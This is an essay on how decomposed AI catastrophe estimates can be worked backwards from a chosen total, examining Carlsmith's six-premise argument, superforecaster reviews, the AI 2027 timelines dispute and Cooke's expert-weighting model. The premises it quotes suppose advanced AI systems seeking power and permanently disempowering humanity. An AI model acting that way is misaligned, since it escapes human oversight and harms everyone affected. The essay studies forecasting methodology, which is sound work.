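# Structured Expert Elicitation and AI Risk Estimates Worked Backwards from the Answer

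## How an AI risk estimate can be worked backwards from its answer

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining and combining experts' judgements of uncertain quantities. Engineers, climate scientists and volcanologists use it when they have too few measurements to settle a question. Much of the procedure depends on decomposition, in which an analyst splits an uncertain quantity into parts, experts judge each part separately, and the analyst recombines their answers. The first large-scale use of decomposition on a complex engineered system was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the study's analysts broke a reactor failure into smaller events, assigned a probability to each, and combined those probabilities through a logical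 structure into an overall figure.

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have adopted the method. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues, makes it a basic principle to split a risk scenario into steps and estimate each one, because even experienced assessors struggle to estimate the risk of the whole scenario. The European Union's Code of Practice adds to the demand for estimates by asking companies with the most advanced models to estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on what those methods are.

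A decomposed estimate can go wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. A forecaster who has a total in mind (the target) before judging any of the parts can choose or adjust the inputs until they multiply to that total. This is called back-solving. The result looks like the output of a calculation, but the forecaster had it beforehand, so the calculation has added no information.

### Six premises and their product

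The inputs to such a calculation are subjective probabilities. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, describe a subjective probability as a measure of degree of belief, which reflects what a person knows and can change from one situation to another. A conditional probability is a degree of belief in one thing, supposing that another is true. Multiplying it by the probability of the thing supposed gives the probability that both are true. If a meteorologist gives a probability of 0.4 to rain on the first day, and 0.8 to rain on the second day supposing that the first is wet, then the probability of rain on both days must be 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A meteorologist who says 0.2 instead is incoherent, because the three numbers break the laws of probability.

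Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built an estimate of this form with six steps. Joseph Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and several outside reviewers later put their own numbers on the same steps. In plain words, with his credence (degree of belief) after each, the premises are that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans. (65%)
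2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. (80%)
3. Building such systems so that they do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that do, yet still look attractive to deploy. (40%)
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. (65%)
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (40%)
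6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it drastically cuts the value of the futures still open to civilisation. (95%)

Each credence after the first supposes that all the earlier premises hold, so the probability that all six hold is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith described his numbers as unstable and subjective. He treated their product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and said he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for that. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives the new total but does not change the six printed credences.

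In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) give the usual reason for breaking an estimate into parts, which is that it spares experts from doing sophisticated modelling in their heads. Carlsmith also wanted to make disagreement more productive. A reader who thinks 5% is absurd can find the premise where they disagree with Carlsmith. Both benefits depend on the inputs being real judgements.

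### Doubling the total with small changes

A forecaster who wants 10% could start from Carlsmith's numbers and raise them to fit. This is only an arithmetic exercise, and nothing suggests that Carlsmith revised his own figure this way. The last premise has almost no room to rise, so the forecaster leaves it at 0.95 and multiplies each of the other five by the same factor. That factor is the fifth root of the ratio of the target to the original product, (0.10 / 0.0514)^(1/5), or about 1.14.

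| Premise | Carlsmith | Five inputs raised | One input raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product | 5.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The total has roughly doubled, though no input has moved by more than about 11 percentage points. It is hard to argue that 0.46 is a less reasonable answer than 0.40 when the question is how difficult it will be to align systems that do not exist yet. Getting the same 10% by changing only the third premise would mean nearly doubling it, to 0.78, and people would be more likely to dispute a change that large.

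Honest mistakes of the same size would do much less damage. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which five shifts in the same direction add up in full, while shifts in random directions partly cancel. A forecaster who misjudged each of the five inputs by a factor of 1.14, as likely up as down, would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3 in the total, whereas the back-solver is off by nearly 2. Formal work on decomposition has often dealt with random errors rather than a shared lean towards a target. For example, *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988) compares decomposed and direct judgements by their random error.

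When an estimate is the product of six probabilities, a forecaster can choose the total and any five inputs, then solve for the sixth, as long as it comes out between 0 and 1. Infinitely many sets of inputs give the same total, so nobody can tell from the total alone whether the inputs were tuned to reach it. Publishing the inputs only partly helps, because someone could sincerely believe every number in the middle column. Checking whether each input is plausible doesn't help much either. When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into his own premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so a forecaster could reach any target in between without using an input that Carlsmith would have found outlandish.

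A forecaster can also adjust the number of steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* takes its example from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a probability of at most 50%, and arrived at 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them and his chance of winning the nomination was 75% on prediction markets. Part of the problem was that each probability had to assume Trump had passed the earlier stages, and it is hard to imagine how much four surprises in a row would change one's picture of the world. People also tend to give middling probabilities to whatever they are asked about, so each added stage lowers the product, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the same method of making an event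 look unlikely, which is to use many sub-events and slightly underestimate the probability of each.

The trick also works in the other direction. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and who feels that 99% is reasonable for any given year. Together, those yearly estimates imply a 63% chance of extinction over the hundred years.

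### Back-solving and coherence checks

Adjusting an input is sometimes legitimate. A forecaster may have good direct evidence about the total that conflicts with the product of the inputs. In a coherence check, the forecaster compares a direct estimate of the total with the total that the inputs imply, and revises whichever has less support.

Lindley and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the probability of dying from cancer at 0.35. The same person gives a 0.40 probability of ever developing cancer and a 0.70 probability of dying from it if so, which together imply 0.28. The researchers assume that the three stated numbers are equally precise and have unrelated errors. They then weight the direct and implied estimates by their precision and get 0.31. The implied estimate gets more weight because an error in either of its factors shrinks when multiplied by the other, which is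 below 1. By their formula, the reconciled figure is about 2.5 times as precise as the original 0.35.

The formula depends on the errors being unrelated. Suppose the person remembers having said 0.35 and sets the chance of dying from an acquired cancer at 0.875 so that the product matches. The formula still returns 0.35 with about twice the original precision, although the second route has added no information. Lindley and colleagues wrote that one cannot usually get independent repeated measurements of one person's belief, because the person "is likely to remember his previous thoughts and responses".

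Carlsmith had this problem too. To guard against framing effects, he restated his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, and he doubted that the exercise did much against bias because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. The second 5% therefore seems to be weak evidence for the first.

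When a forecaster's total conflicts with the inputs, one of them has to change. The statistician Leonard Savage, in a passage that Lindley and colleagues quote, wrote that "we sacrifice the unsure opinion to the sure ones", but complained that he knew of nothing that made "sure" and "unsure" less vague. A forecaster who worked backwards from the total can therefore claim that the total was the sure opinion. That claim is credible if the total has independent support, such as a long accident record, and if the forecaster would have let a well-supported input overturn it. AI catastrophe has no accident record, and direct estimates of it mostly rest on general impressions and on what other people think.

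It can be hard to tell whether a real estimate was worked backwards from its answer. Carlsmith had general doubts about his argument as a whole, because visions of the future this specific tend to be wrong and the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for worrying about it. He tried to "hazily incorporate" such considerations into his probabilities. That may well have been good judgement, and he was open about it, but it means that doubts about the conclusion changed the individual inputs by amounts that readers can't recover.

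A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, shows more clearly how an estimate was adjusted. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad.) A year earlier, the writer had put probabilities on 11 claims, computed 37.5%, found that "far too high", and applied three correction factors that reduced it to 3.38%. The writer now calls the cut a mistake. Discomfort with the total came before the corrections, but this is not quite back-solving, since nothing in the post suggests that the writer was aiming at a particular number. Because the corrections were separate from the 11 inputs, anyone could see them, and a year later the writer could review each one, dropping two and reducing the third.

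Some conflict between a direct judgement and its parts is normal. Gomez and colleagues had 96 people forecast three decisions by public figures, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability, then estimated the chance of success the decision-maker would want before acting and the actual chance of success. To be consistent, they only had to put the direct forecast above 50% when their estimate of the actual chance was higher than the chance they thought the decision-maker would want, and below 50% when it was lower. Nearly 64% of participants failed to do this at least once. So if a published total and its inputs fit together perfectly, the forecaster has quite possibly compared them and changed something. Whether that was a coherence check or back-solving depends on what the forecaster changed and why, which the final numbers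 don't show.

A forecaster may work backwards from an answer without knowing it. People who do this deliberately want a frightening or soothing number, but it can also happen unnoticed when a forecaster simply remembers an earlier number. The forecaster multiplies six credences, feels that the product is too low, and returns to the input that seemed shakiest, where some consideration always seems to deserve more weight. Anchoring, the pull of a number already in mind on the next judgement, could bias the inputs even before the forecaster multiplies them. Rules against tuning might deter deliberate adjustment, but not adjustment by forecasters who would sincerely deny having done it.

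### Three kinds of safeguard

Behavioural aggregation combines experts' judgements through discussion or exchanged feedback. The classic form is the Delphi technique, in which panel members answer in rounds and revise their answers after seeing what the others said. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified Delphi called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) to estimate how much language models add to the risk in particular scenarios, with the aim of reducing overconfidence. Discussion is meant to correct the errors of a single expert, who may lack a fact that a colleague has or may have misread the question. An expert may also find an estimate of 0.46 harder to defend to colleagues than to write down. However, if all the panel members arrive with the same target answer, nobody will object to it.

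Performance-weighted pooling averages experts' probability distributions, weighting each expert by how well they answer questions whose answers are known. Equal weighting is simpler, but it gives an eminent expert whose ranges rarely contain the truth as much influence as anyone else, which performance weights are meant to correct. Performance weighting has mostly been used for continuous quantities. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) applies its own method of combining expert judgements to all 45 studies in Delft University of Technology's expert-judgement database. Performance weighting fits one-off events less well, because each expert gives a single probability instead of a distribution.

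Analysts check how an expert uses the probability scale by testing the expert's calibration on seed questions, which come from the expert's own field and have answers that the analyst knows or soon will. The question the study is meant to answer is called the target question, though "target" here doesn't mean a total that someone has in mind. Lindley and colleagues explain calibration with a weather forecaster. If rain falls on only half of the days to which the forecaster gives a probability of 2/3, a listener can treat that forecaster's 2/3 as 1/2. When experts give ranges, calibration is called statistical accuracy, and it measures how well the stated probabilities match the share of true values that fall inside the ranges. A range can be wide enough to contain the true value and still be useless, so analysts also compute an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's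 distributions are compared with a flat one. Analysts can use the results from seed questions to weight experts when pooling their estimates, and a single forecaster can use them to spot a habit of overconfidence.

All three were designed to make estimates more accurate. Whether they also stop forecasters from fitting inputs to a target, or expose those who do, is a separate question. Suppose a forecaster with excellent intuition correctly senses that the risk is 3%, then chooses probabilities for six premises that multiply to 3%. The total is accurate, but a foundation that spends its money on the premise with the highest number is relying on a figure chosen only to make the total come out right. Another forecaster might judge all six premises in good faith, never look at the product, underestimate how strongly the premises are correlated, and miss the true risk by a factor of ten.

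## What published AI risk estimates show

Anyone who suspects a forecaster of fitting inputs to a target has to work from what the forecaster published: the final numbers, the remarks around them and any later revisions. Carlsmith's report is a good place to start because he wrote down more of his doubts than most forecasters do.

### Carlsmith's reformulations

Alongside his probabilities, Carlsmith lists three weaknesses of many-step arguments: forecasters may update too little on the earlier steps, extra steps tend to lower the final probability, and the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. He adds that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to happen.

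Carlsmith's partial remedy was an appendix with three reformulations. One is the three-premise version that again came to about 5%. The other two put the argument in positive terms, as the chance that things go well, once with three steps and once with six. Each figure in the positive versions is 100% minus its negative counterpart, so 65% becomes 35% and 80% becomes 20%. A coherent person's answers should show this pattern, but subtracting the original figures from 100% would also produce it. If Carlsmith subtracted, the exercise could not have revealed a framing effect.

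He wrote that he had tried to make his probabilities "consistent across the board". This could mean that he checked the versions for coherence and changed whichever numbers he trusted least. He found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful", which suggests that it could have changed his mind. He also gives a reason where the short version departs from the long one, putting alignment difficulty at 35% instead of 40% because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives to build the systems. But the remark could also mean that he already had 5% from the six premises and chose three new inputs that would produce the same answer. It fits both readings because he doesn't say which numbers he changed.

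The arithmetic doesn't show whether Carlsmith worked backwards from a total either. The three premises multiply to 4.6% and the six to 5.1%. But the short version covers every scenario in the long one, plus those in which catastrophe comes without strong incentives, so its total should be at least as high. Raising its last premise from 20% to 25% would have given 5.7% and removed the conflict. Someone solving for 5.1% would have come closer than Carlsmith did. Someone who only wanted both versions to round to 5% might have chosen the same numbers, but so might someone who rounds every probability to the nearest five percentage points and doesn't mind a half-point discrepancy. He also reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood and with whichever considerations he was thinking about, so he could easily have adjusted the inputs toward a remembered total without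 noticing.

### The revision to above 10%

Carlsmith explained his later change of mind in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Fairly soon after releasing the report, he noticed that his 5% estimate, combined with his 65% probability that the relevant systems would be built by 2070, implied that humanity had about a 92% chance of being fine if they were built. When he imagined facing machines that surpass people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more scared than an 8% risk would justify.

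Carlsmith checked part of the argument for coherence and favoured his direct judgement. He left the six printed credences unchanged, so anyone who multiplies them can see that the new total doesn't come from them. If he had raised the credences for five premises until the product was 10%, the report would have looked more rigorous, but readers would have lost the only visible sign of how the estimate changed.

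It is less clear whether Carlsmith was right to let the fear guide his estimate. He gives the example of someone with a flying phobia, who knows that the risk of a crash will feel much higher once they are on the plane but shouldn't raise their estimate today. He trusts his future self more about AI because that self will have seen much more, but he calls this a judgement call.

Carlsmith also tests his revision against a rule about changing one's mind. A coherent forecaster at 5% can't think it more than 50% likely that they will later be at 10%. If they did, their expected future credence would be above 5% even if it fell to zero in every other case, so they should already have raised their estimate. Carlsmith more than doubled his. He acknowledges that he may have received evidence strong enough to justify this, or that he may have been wrong in 2021. Either could be true without back-solving,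 though the original 5% could still have been a target.

### The Good Judgment review

A larger set of answers to the same six questions comes from Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on shorter-range questions. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, paid for the work. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, each reviewed the report alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and where other superforecasters added their own. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's final forecasts.

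| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' medians, working alone | Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems feasible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
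| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. The disempowerment premise alone accounts for a factor of eight. Carlsmith had hoped for this kind of productive disagreement. It is also weak evidence that the group wasn't leaning towards a low total, since people who want a low total have no reason to raise half their inputs. Carlsmith has updated only somewhat towards their numbers. The written arguments didn't persuade him much, and he regards the last premise as largely a question of ethics, on which he is less inclined to defer to forecasters.

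The superforecasters' final medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median total was 1%. A product of medians need not equal the median of the products, so this gap doesn't show that the superforecasters were incoherent or that they avoided tuning their inputs. Suppose three people judge two premises. Ann says 0.9 and 0.1, Ben says 0.1 and 0.9, and Cat says 0.5 and 0.5. Their products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, so the median product is 0.09. But the median for each premise is 0.5, and those medians multiply to 0.25. All three people are coherent, and any of them could have worked backwards from a total.

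The same thing happened with real forecasters in the first round. Their median estimates for the premises multiply to 0.9%, three times the median total, so the gap is in the opposite direction from May 2023. Yet most individual reviewers were coherent. In the public spreadsheet, 17 of the 21 have a usable single number for every premise and for the total. For 13 of those 17, the stated total equals the product of the six premise estimates, allowing for rounding.

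A stated total that matches the product of its inputs doesn't show that the reviewer started from the total. One reviewer's six probabilities multiply to roughly 0.00001%, and the reviewer's stated total is 0.000009%. The reviewer almost certainly got this total by multiplying, since it is hard to believe that anyone would start with that figure and then look for six probabilities to justify it. A total of 0.5% that matches its inputs is more ambiguous, because people do have numbers like 0.5% in mind before they calculate anything.

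The other four reviewers gave totals that don't match the product of their inputs. Two were off by less than a factor of two: one gave 5% when the inputs multiply to 2.8%, and the other gave 12% when they multiply to 16%. The third gave 5% against a product of 0.007%, and the fourth gave 15% against 0.4%. In these two larger mismatches, the total is the same figure that the reviewer gave for the disempowerment premise, so both reviewers may have misread the question. The mismatches show little more than that these four people didn't finish fitting their inputs to the totals they stated. The reviewers may still have tuned their inputs to some other number, or tuned them carelessly.

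Carlsmith's earlier reviewers show a similar pattern. Nine of them gave probabilities for all six premises, and eight of those nine gave totals within a percentage point of the product of their probabilities. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities multiply to 44% but who gave a total of 65%. He worried that multiplying many stages biases the answer downwards, and he made the correction in the total, where readers can see it.

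Good Judgment also asked its reviewers whether the product of their inputs differed significantly from the probability they would have given without the breakdown, and in which direction. A forecaster who disliked the product could then say so instead of quietly adjusting a premise. But the question came in the last section of the survey, after reviewers had had the chance to compare the two figures, so someone who had worked backwards from a total could truthfully answer that there was no difference.

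The superforecasters gave a much higher figure, 6%, when asked how likely it was that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, humanity would go extinct or have its future drastically curtailed by 2200 through losing control of it. Dividing their 1% total by the 80% they gave to Carlsmith's first premise gives a comparable figure of only about 1.25%. But the 6% question covers another 130 years and doesn't require events to follow Carlsmith's particular steps. It also assumes AGI by 2070, which the group thought less likely than Carlsmith's first premise, giving it only a 40% chance. The wording may well have affected their answers, but the questions differ too much for the gap to show that either number is wrong.

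### The multiple stage fallacy

Good Judgment included its question about direct estimates because of an objection that many of Carlsmith's critics share. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Nate Silver's Trump forecast to argue that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to give totals that are far too low. He says people update too little, assign middling probabilities, and neglect other routes to the outcome, and he advises them not to reason this way at all. When Trump had two stages left, prediction markets implied something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, and Yudkowsky notes that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them.

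Readers of the post objected to the name because splitting an event into stages isn't itself a fallacy, even if the mistakes Yudkowsky describes are. One reader who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters broke questions down this way all the time.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Using the three-premise version, he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low because he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy. He preferred three premises to six because an argument style that drives every answer to 12.5% does less harm than one that drives it to 1.5%. Someone who answers 50% to every question would get 12.5% with three questions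 and about 1.5% with six.

His deeper complaint is that Carlsmith's argument lets humanity escape if any one of six premises fails, whereas Soares thinks survival requires several things to go right together. He thinks a forecaster should list those conditions as well and try to reconcile the two lists. With the second list, the same habit of giving middling answers would raise the risk estimate instead of lowering it. Someone who gives 50% to each of three conditions for survival ends up with an 87.5% chance of doom.

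Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, made a related point by comparing the problem to board games, where players often think about positions from which they would be confident of winning. For AI, that would be a state in which no actor is likely to deploy a system that seizes power. If many actors might deploy one, it may be right to assign a very high probability to one of them eventually doing so, but people asked about catastrophe tend to picture a particular system and feel that 95% would be overconfident. Lifland's own six inputs multiply to 30%. Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes would bring in many issues outside his report's scope, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

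Carlsmith's main defence, in his replies to Soares, is that some claims do have many parts. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, you should estimate the probability of each part and multiply. He thinks the skill lies in splitting an argument where it naturally divides and making any shared cause a separate premise. In Trump's case, that premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. For AI, he thinks the minimum is close to three stages, which a direct estimate can overlook: the systems have to arrive, aligning them has to be a real problem, and people have to fail at it.

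Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, pointed out that a product may be low because the method is biased or because the event really does need several things to happen. He was uneasy about people who only consider the first explanation, and suggested splitting some probability between the two.

I doubt anyone could do that without looking at the total, which is where the dispute matters for back-solving.

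Forecasters who believe in the fallacy have a legitimate reason to raise their inputs after seeing a low product, but it is equally legitimate to keep them unchanged if one believes that direct estimates hide necessary steps. Without independent evidence of how large the bias is, the size of the correction will depend on what total seems right. Soares handled this well by leaving his three inputs as they were and saying separately that 77% seemed a bit low.

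### Accusations and admissions

When Carlsmith posted a draft of the report in 2021, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, came close to accusing him of back-solving. Bensinger thought he had seen people in the effective altruism movement start with a sense that the risk is serious, worry that saying 25% or 70% would make them look like crackpots, and then look for a way to justify something between 1% and 10%. He said he didn't know whether this applied to Carlsmith, and admitted that it was rude to open a conversation by psychologising. Carlsmith answered that he had tried not to lowball the number to seem respectable or inflate it out of caution, but that it was hard to eliminate bias in either direction.

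Nobody can tell from the published numbers whether an estimate was sincere or worked backwards from the answer. A total of 5% falls inside the range Bensinger finds suspicious, but anyone who sincerely thinks the risk is about 5% would give the same total. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* still contains the clearest admission of discomfort with a total, which its writer volunteered.

The 2025 dispute over *AI 2027* produced better evidence, because the people involved discussed how they had arrived at their date. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027, published alongside a quantitative timelines model. The pseudonymous writer titotal criticized that model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Lifland, one of the modellers, checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He disagreed with titotal on method but accepted some of the criticisms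 and promised several changes.

*The practical value of flawed models* explains that much of the argument was about one curve. The modellers tracked the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and gave a 45% probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. The post's writer had earlier set that probability to roughly zero when experimenting with the model's code, because such growth looked suspect. The modellers conceded that their choice of function was fairly arbitrary, and that an early date was significantly less likely without this kind of growth, though still more than 10% likely. An input like this is well suited to back-solving because it changes the answer a lot and little evidence constrains it. The modellers could therefore have fitted the curve to a date, but this doesn't show that they did.

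According to one of the authors, who later went over the history with Lifland, they first set AGI in 2027 because that was one author's median at the time, based on general arguments and a very crude version of what later became part of the model. They then worked on the scenario and the supporting research in parallel, editing both for months as their views shifted. They therefore had a date before they finished the model, and the people building the model knew that date.

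What the AI 2027 team did before publication counts as evidence against deliberate fitting. By then, the team's medians had moved later than the scenario. In a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a team member wrote that it was too late to rewrite everything to happen a year later, so they published it anyway. In a footnote on the scenario's front page, the team disclosed that their medians were somewhat longer and described 2027 as something like their single most likely year. People determined to get 2027 out of the model would presumably have done so. The early date may still have pulled their medians closer to 2027 than they would otherwise have been, but we can't tell by how much from the published gap.

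### Reading the order from the final numbers

Solving for the last input can give an odd figure, such as 43.7% instead of 45%, that hints at back-solving, but a careful forecaster can easily avoid this by rounding. Rounding the five raised inputs in the earlier example to the nearest five points gives 75%, 90%, 45%, 75% and 45%. With the last premise still at 95%, the product is 9.7%, which is close enough to report as 10%.

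Another possible sign of working backwards from the answer is that all the inputs lean in the same direction. Kokotajlo, for example, gave each of the six premises at least 75%. Someone fitting inputs to a high total would produce that pattern, but so would someone who is consistently pessimistic about how well institutions cope with new technology. That pessimism can affect every answer even though each premise assumes the earlier ones.

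A forecaster who multiplies the inputs honestly will always produce a total that matches them, and so will one who competently works backwards from the total. A match is therefore little evidence of which came first. A mismatch is more informative because it shows that the forecaster didn't force the inputs to give the stated total, but anyone who wants to hide a target can remove the mismatch with a calculator.

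Evidence of whether a forecaster settled the inputs or the total first has to come from outside the final set of numbers. Dated versions help, as with Carlsmith's note of May 2022, which shows that a total changed while its inputs didn't. They would help more if they included the drafts in which a forecaster first wrote down each input. Testimony also helps, but it depends on memory and candour. The account of how *AI 2027* got its date exists because one of its authors and Lifland reconstructed the sequence, as best they could remember it, after the criticism had begun.

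## What seed questions and weights can detect in principle

Published numbers rarely show whether a forecaster back-solved by starting from the total, so an analyst might instead test the forecaster on questions with known answers. The best-developed test is the Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Climate scientists have since used it to estimate how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. The model pools forecasts by performance weighting and works well against overconfidence. Its formulas show why back-solving is much harder to catch.

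### How the Classical Model weights experts

For each uncertain quantity, an expert states three values, or quantiles. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below the lowest, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. The three values mark off four ranges, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. An analyst who knows the answers to N seed questions can count how often the truth fell in each range. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, compares the observed shares s₁ to s₄ with the stated probabilities p₁ to p₄ by computing

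2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where an empty range adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, this number roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable would be at least as large as the number the analyst computed. A score near 0 means that an expert with correct probabilities would hardly ever do so badly.

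Here are two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions:

| Where the truth fell | Expected count | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2N · Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) | | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.002 |

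For Expert A the sum is 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89. A's score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten seeds, because the expected counts aren't whole numbers. Expert B's ranges should have contained the truth about nine times in ten, but did so four times. Ten is the usual number of seeds, and Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, says it is only enough to identify gross differences between experts.

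To measure how concentrated an expert's answer to a question is, the analyst takes the smallest interval containing every expert's quantiles and the true value, then extends it, typically by 10% at each end. The expert's information score for the question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of this interval that the expert's i-th range takes up. The analyst then averages the scores over the seed questions. On an interval from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 40 and 70 scores 0.39, while one who answers 30, 40 and 55, a spread half as wide, scores 0.97.

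An expert's weight is statistical accuracy times information, or zero if statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off. The analyst scales the weights to add up to 1 and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions, which gives the linear pool. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pool on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the value whose pool scores best. The model's theory requires some cut-off but doesn't determine its value. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits the idea of optimising the cut-off to a colleague, Simon French, and mentions that some practitioners prefer to set it low enough to keep every expert in the pool.

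Statistical accuracy affects the product far more than information does. Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically vary by less than a factor of 3, while statistical accuracy scores vary by several orders of magnitude. If A and B are equally informative, A gets more than 450 times B's weight.

### A back-solver with an excellent record

Suppose Expert A has decided that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% and adjusts the answers to every target question until they multiply to 10%. A's weight doesn't change, because the analyst computes both statistical accuracy and the average information score from the seed questions, which A answered honestly. A keeps the 450-fold advantage over Expert B, even if B judged every target question in good faith. Cooke doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from the formulas.

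One variant of the model could make things worse. With Cooke's item weights, the analyst uses the information score for each question separately, so experts can reduce their own influence by giving wider ranges where they know less. But experts also gain influence on a target question by giving a narrow range. Someone working backwards from a total knows which number each input has to be, and may well give a narrow range around it. In the example above, moving from the wide answers to the narrow ones would multiply the expert's weight on that question by 2.5, whether or not the answer was any good.

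Cooke considered that experts might try to steer the result. He required the weights to follow a strictly proper scoring rule, under which experts maximize their expected score only by stating what they really believe. In the Classical Model, this holds in the long run, over many seeds. He rejected choosing whichever weights made the pool perform best on the seeds, partly because experts might respond by "tilting their assessments to achieve a desired outcome".

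Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, describe an expert's score as a function of the stated probabilities and the true value. But a question about catastrophe by 2070 has no true value yet, so an expert loses nothing by shading the answer. An expert with an agenda therefore has reason to answer the seeds honestly, because a good seed score gives the shaded answers more influence. Mixing the seeds in with the target questions wouldn't help much. An expert may not be able to tell whether an analyst already knows last year's emissions figures, but can tell that a question about human extinction isn't a seed.

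Even on the seeds, the rule doesn't reward experts for answering each question honestly. Clemen (2008), in *Comments*, asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly "for each variable". The formula uses only the counts, so which seeds an expert missed makes no difference. With 20 seeds, an expert could give one answer that is certainly too high and one that is certainly too low. On the other 18, the expert could give enormous ranges, with nine medians certainly too high and nine certainly too low. The counts would be 1, 9, 9 and 1, which earns a perfect score of 1 with no honest answers. This is far-fetched, since the enormous ranges would lower the information score and anyone reading the answers would notice, but it shows that the score depends very little on any one answer.

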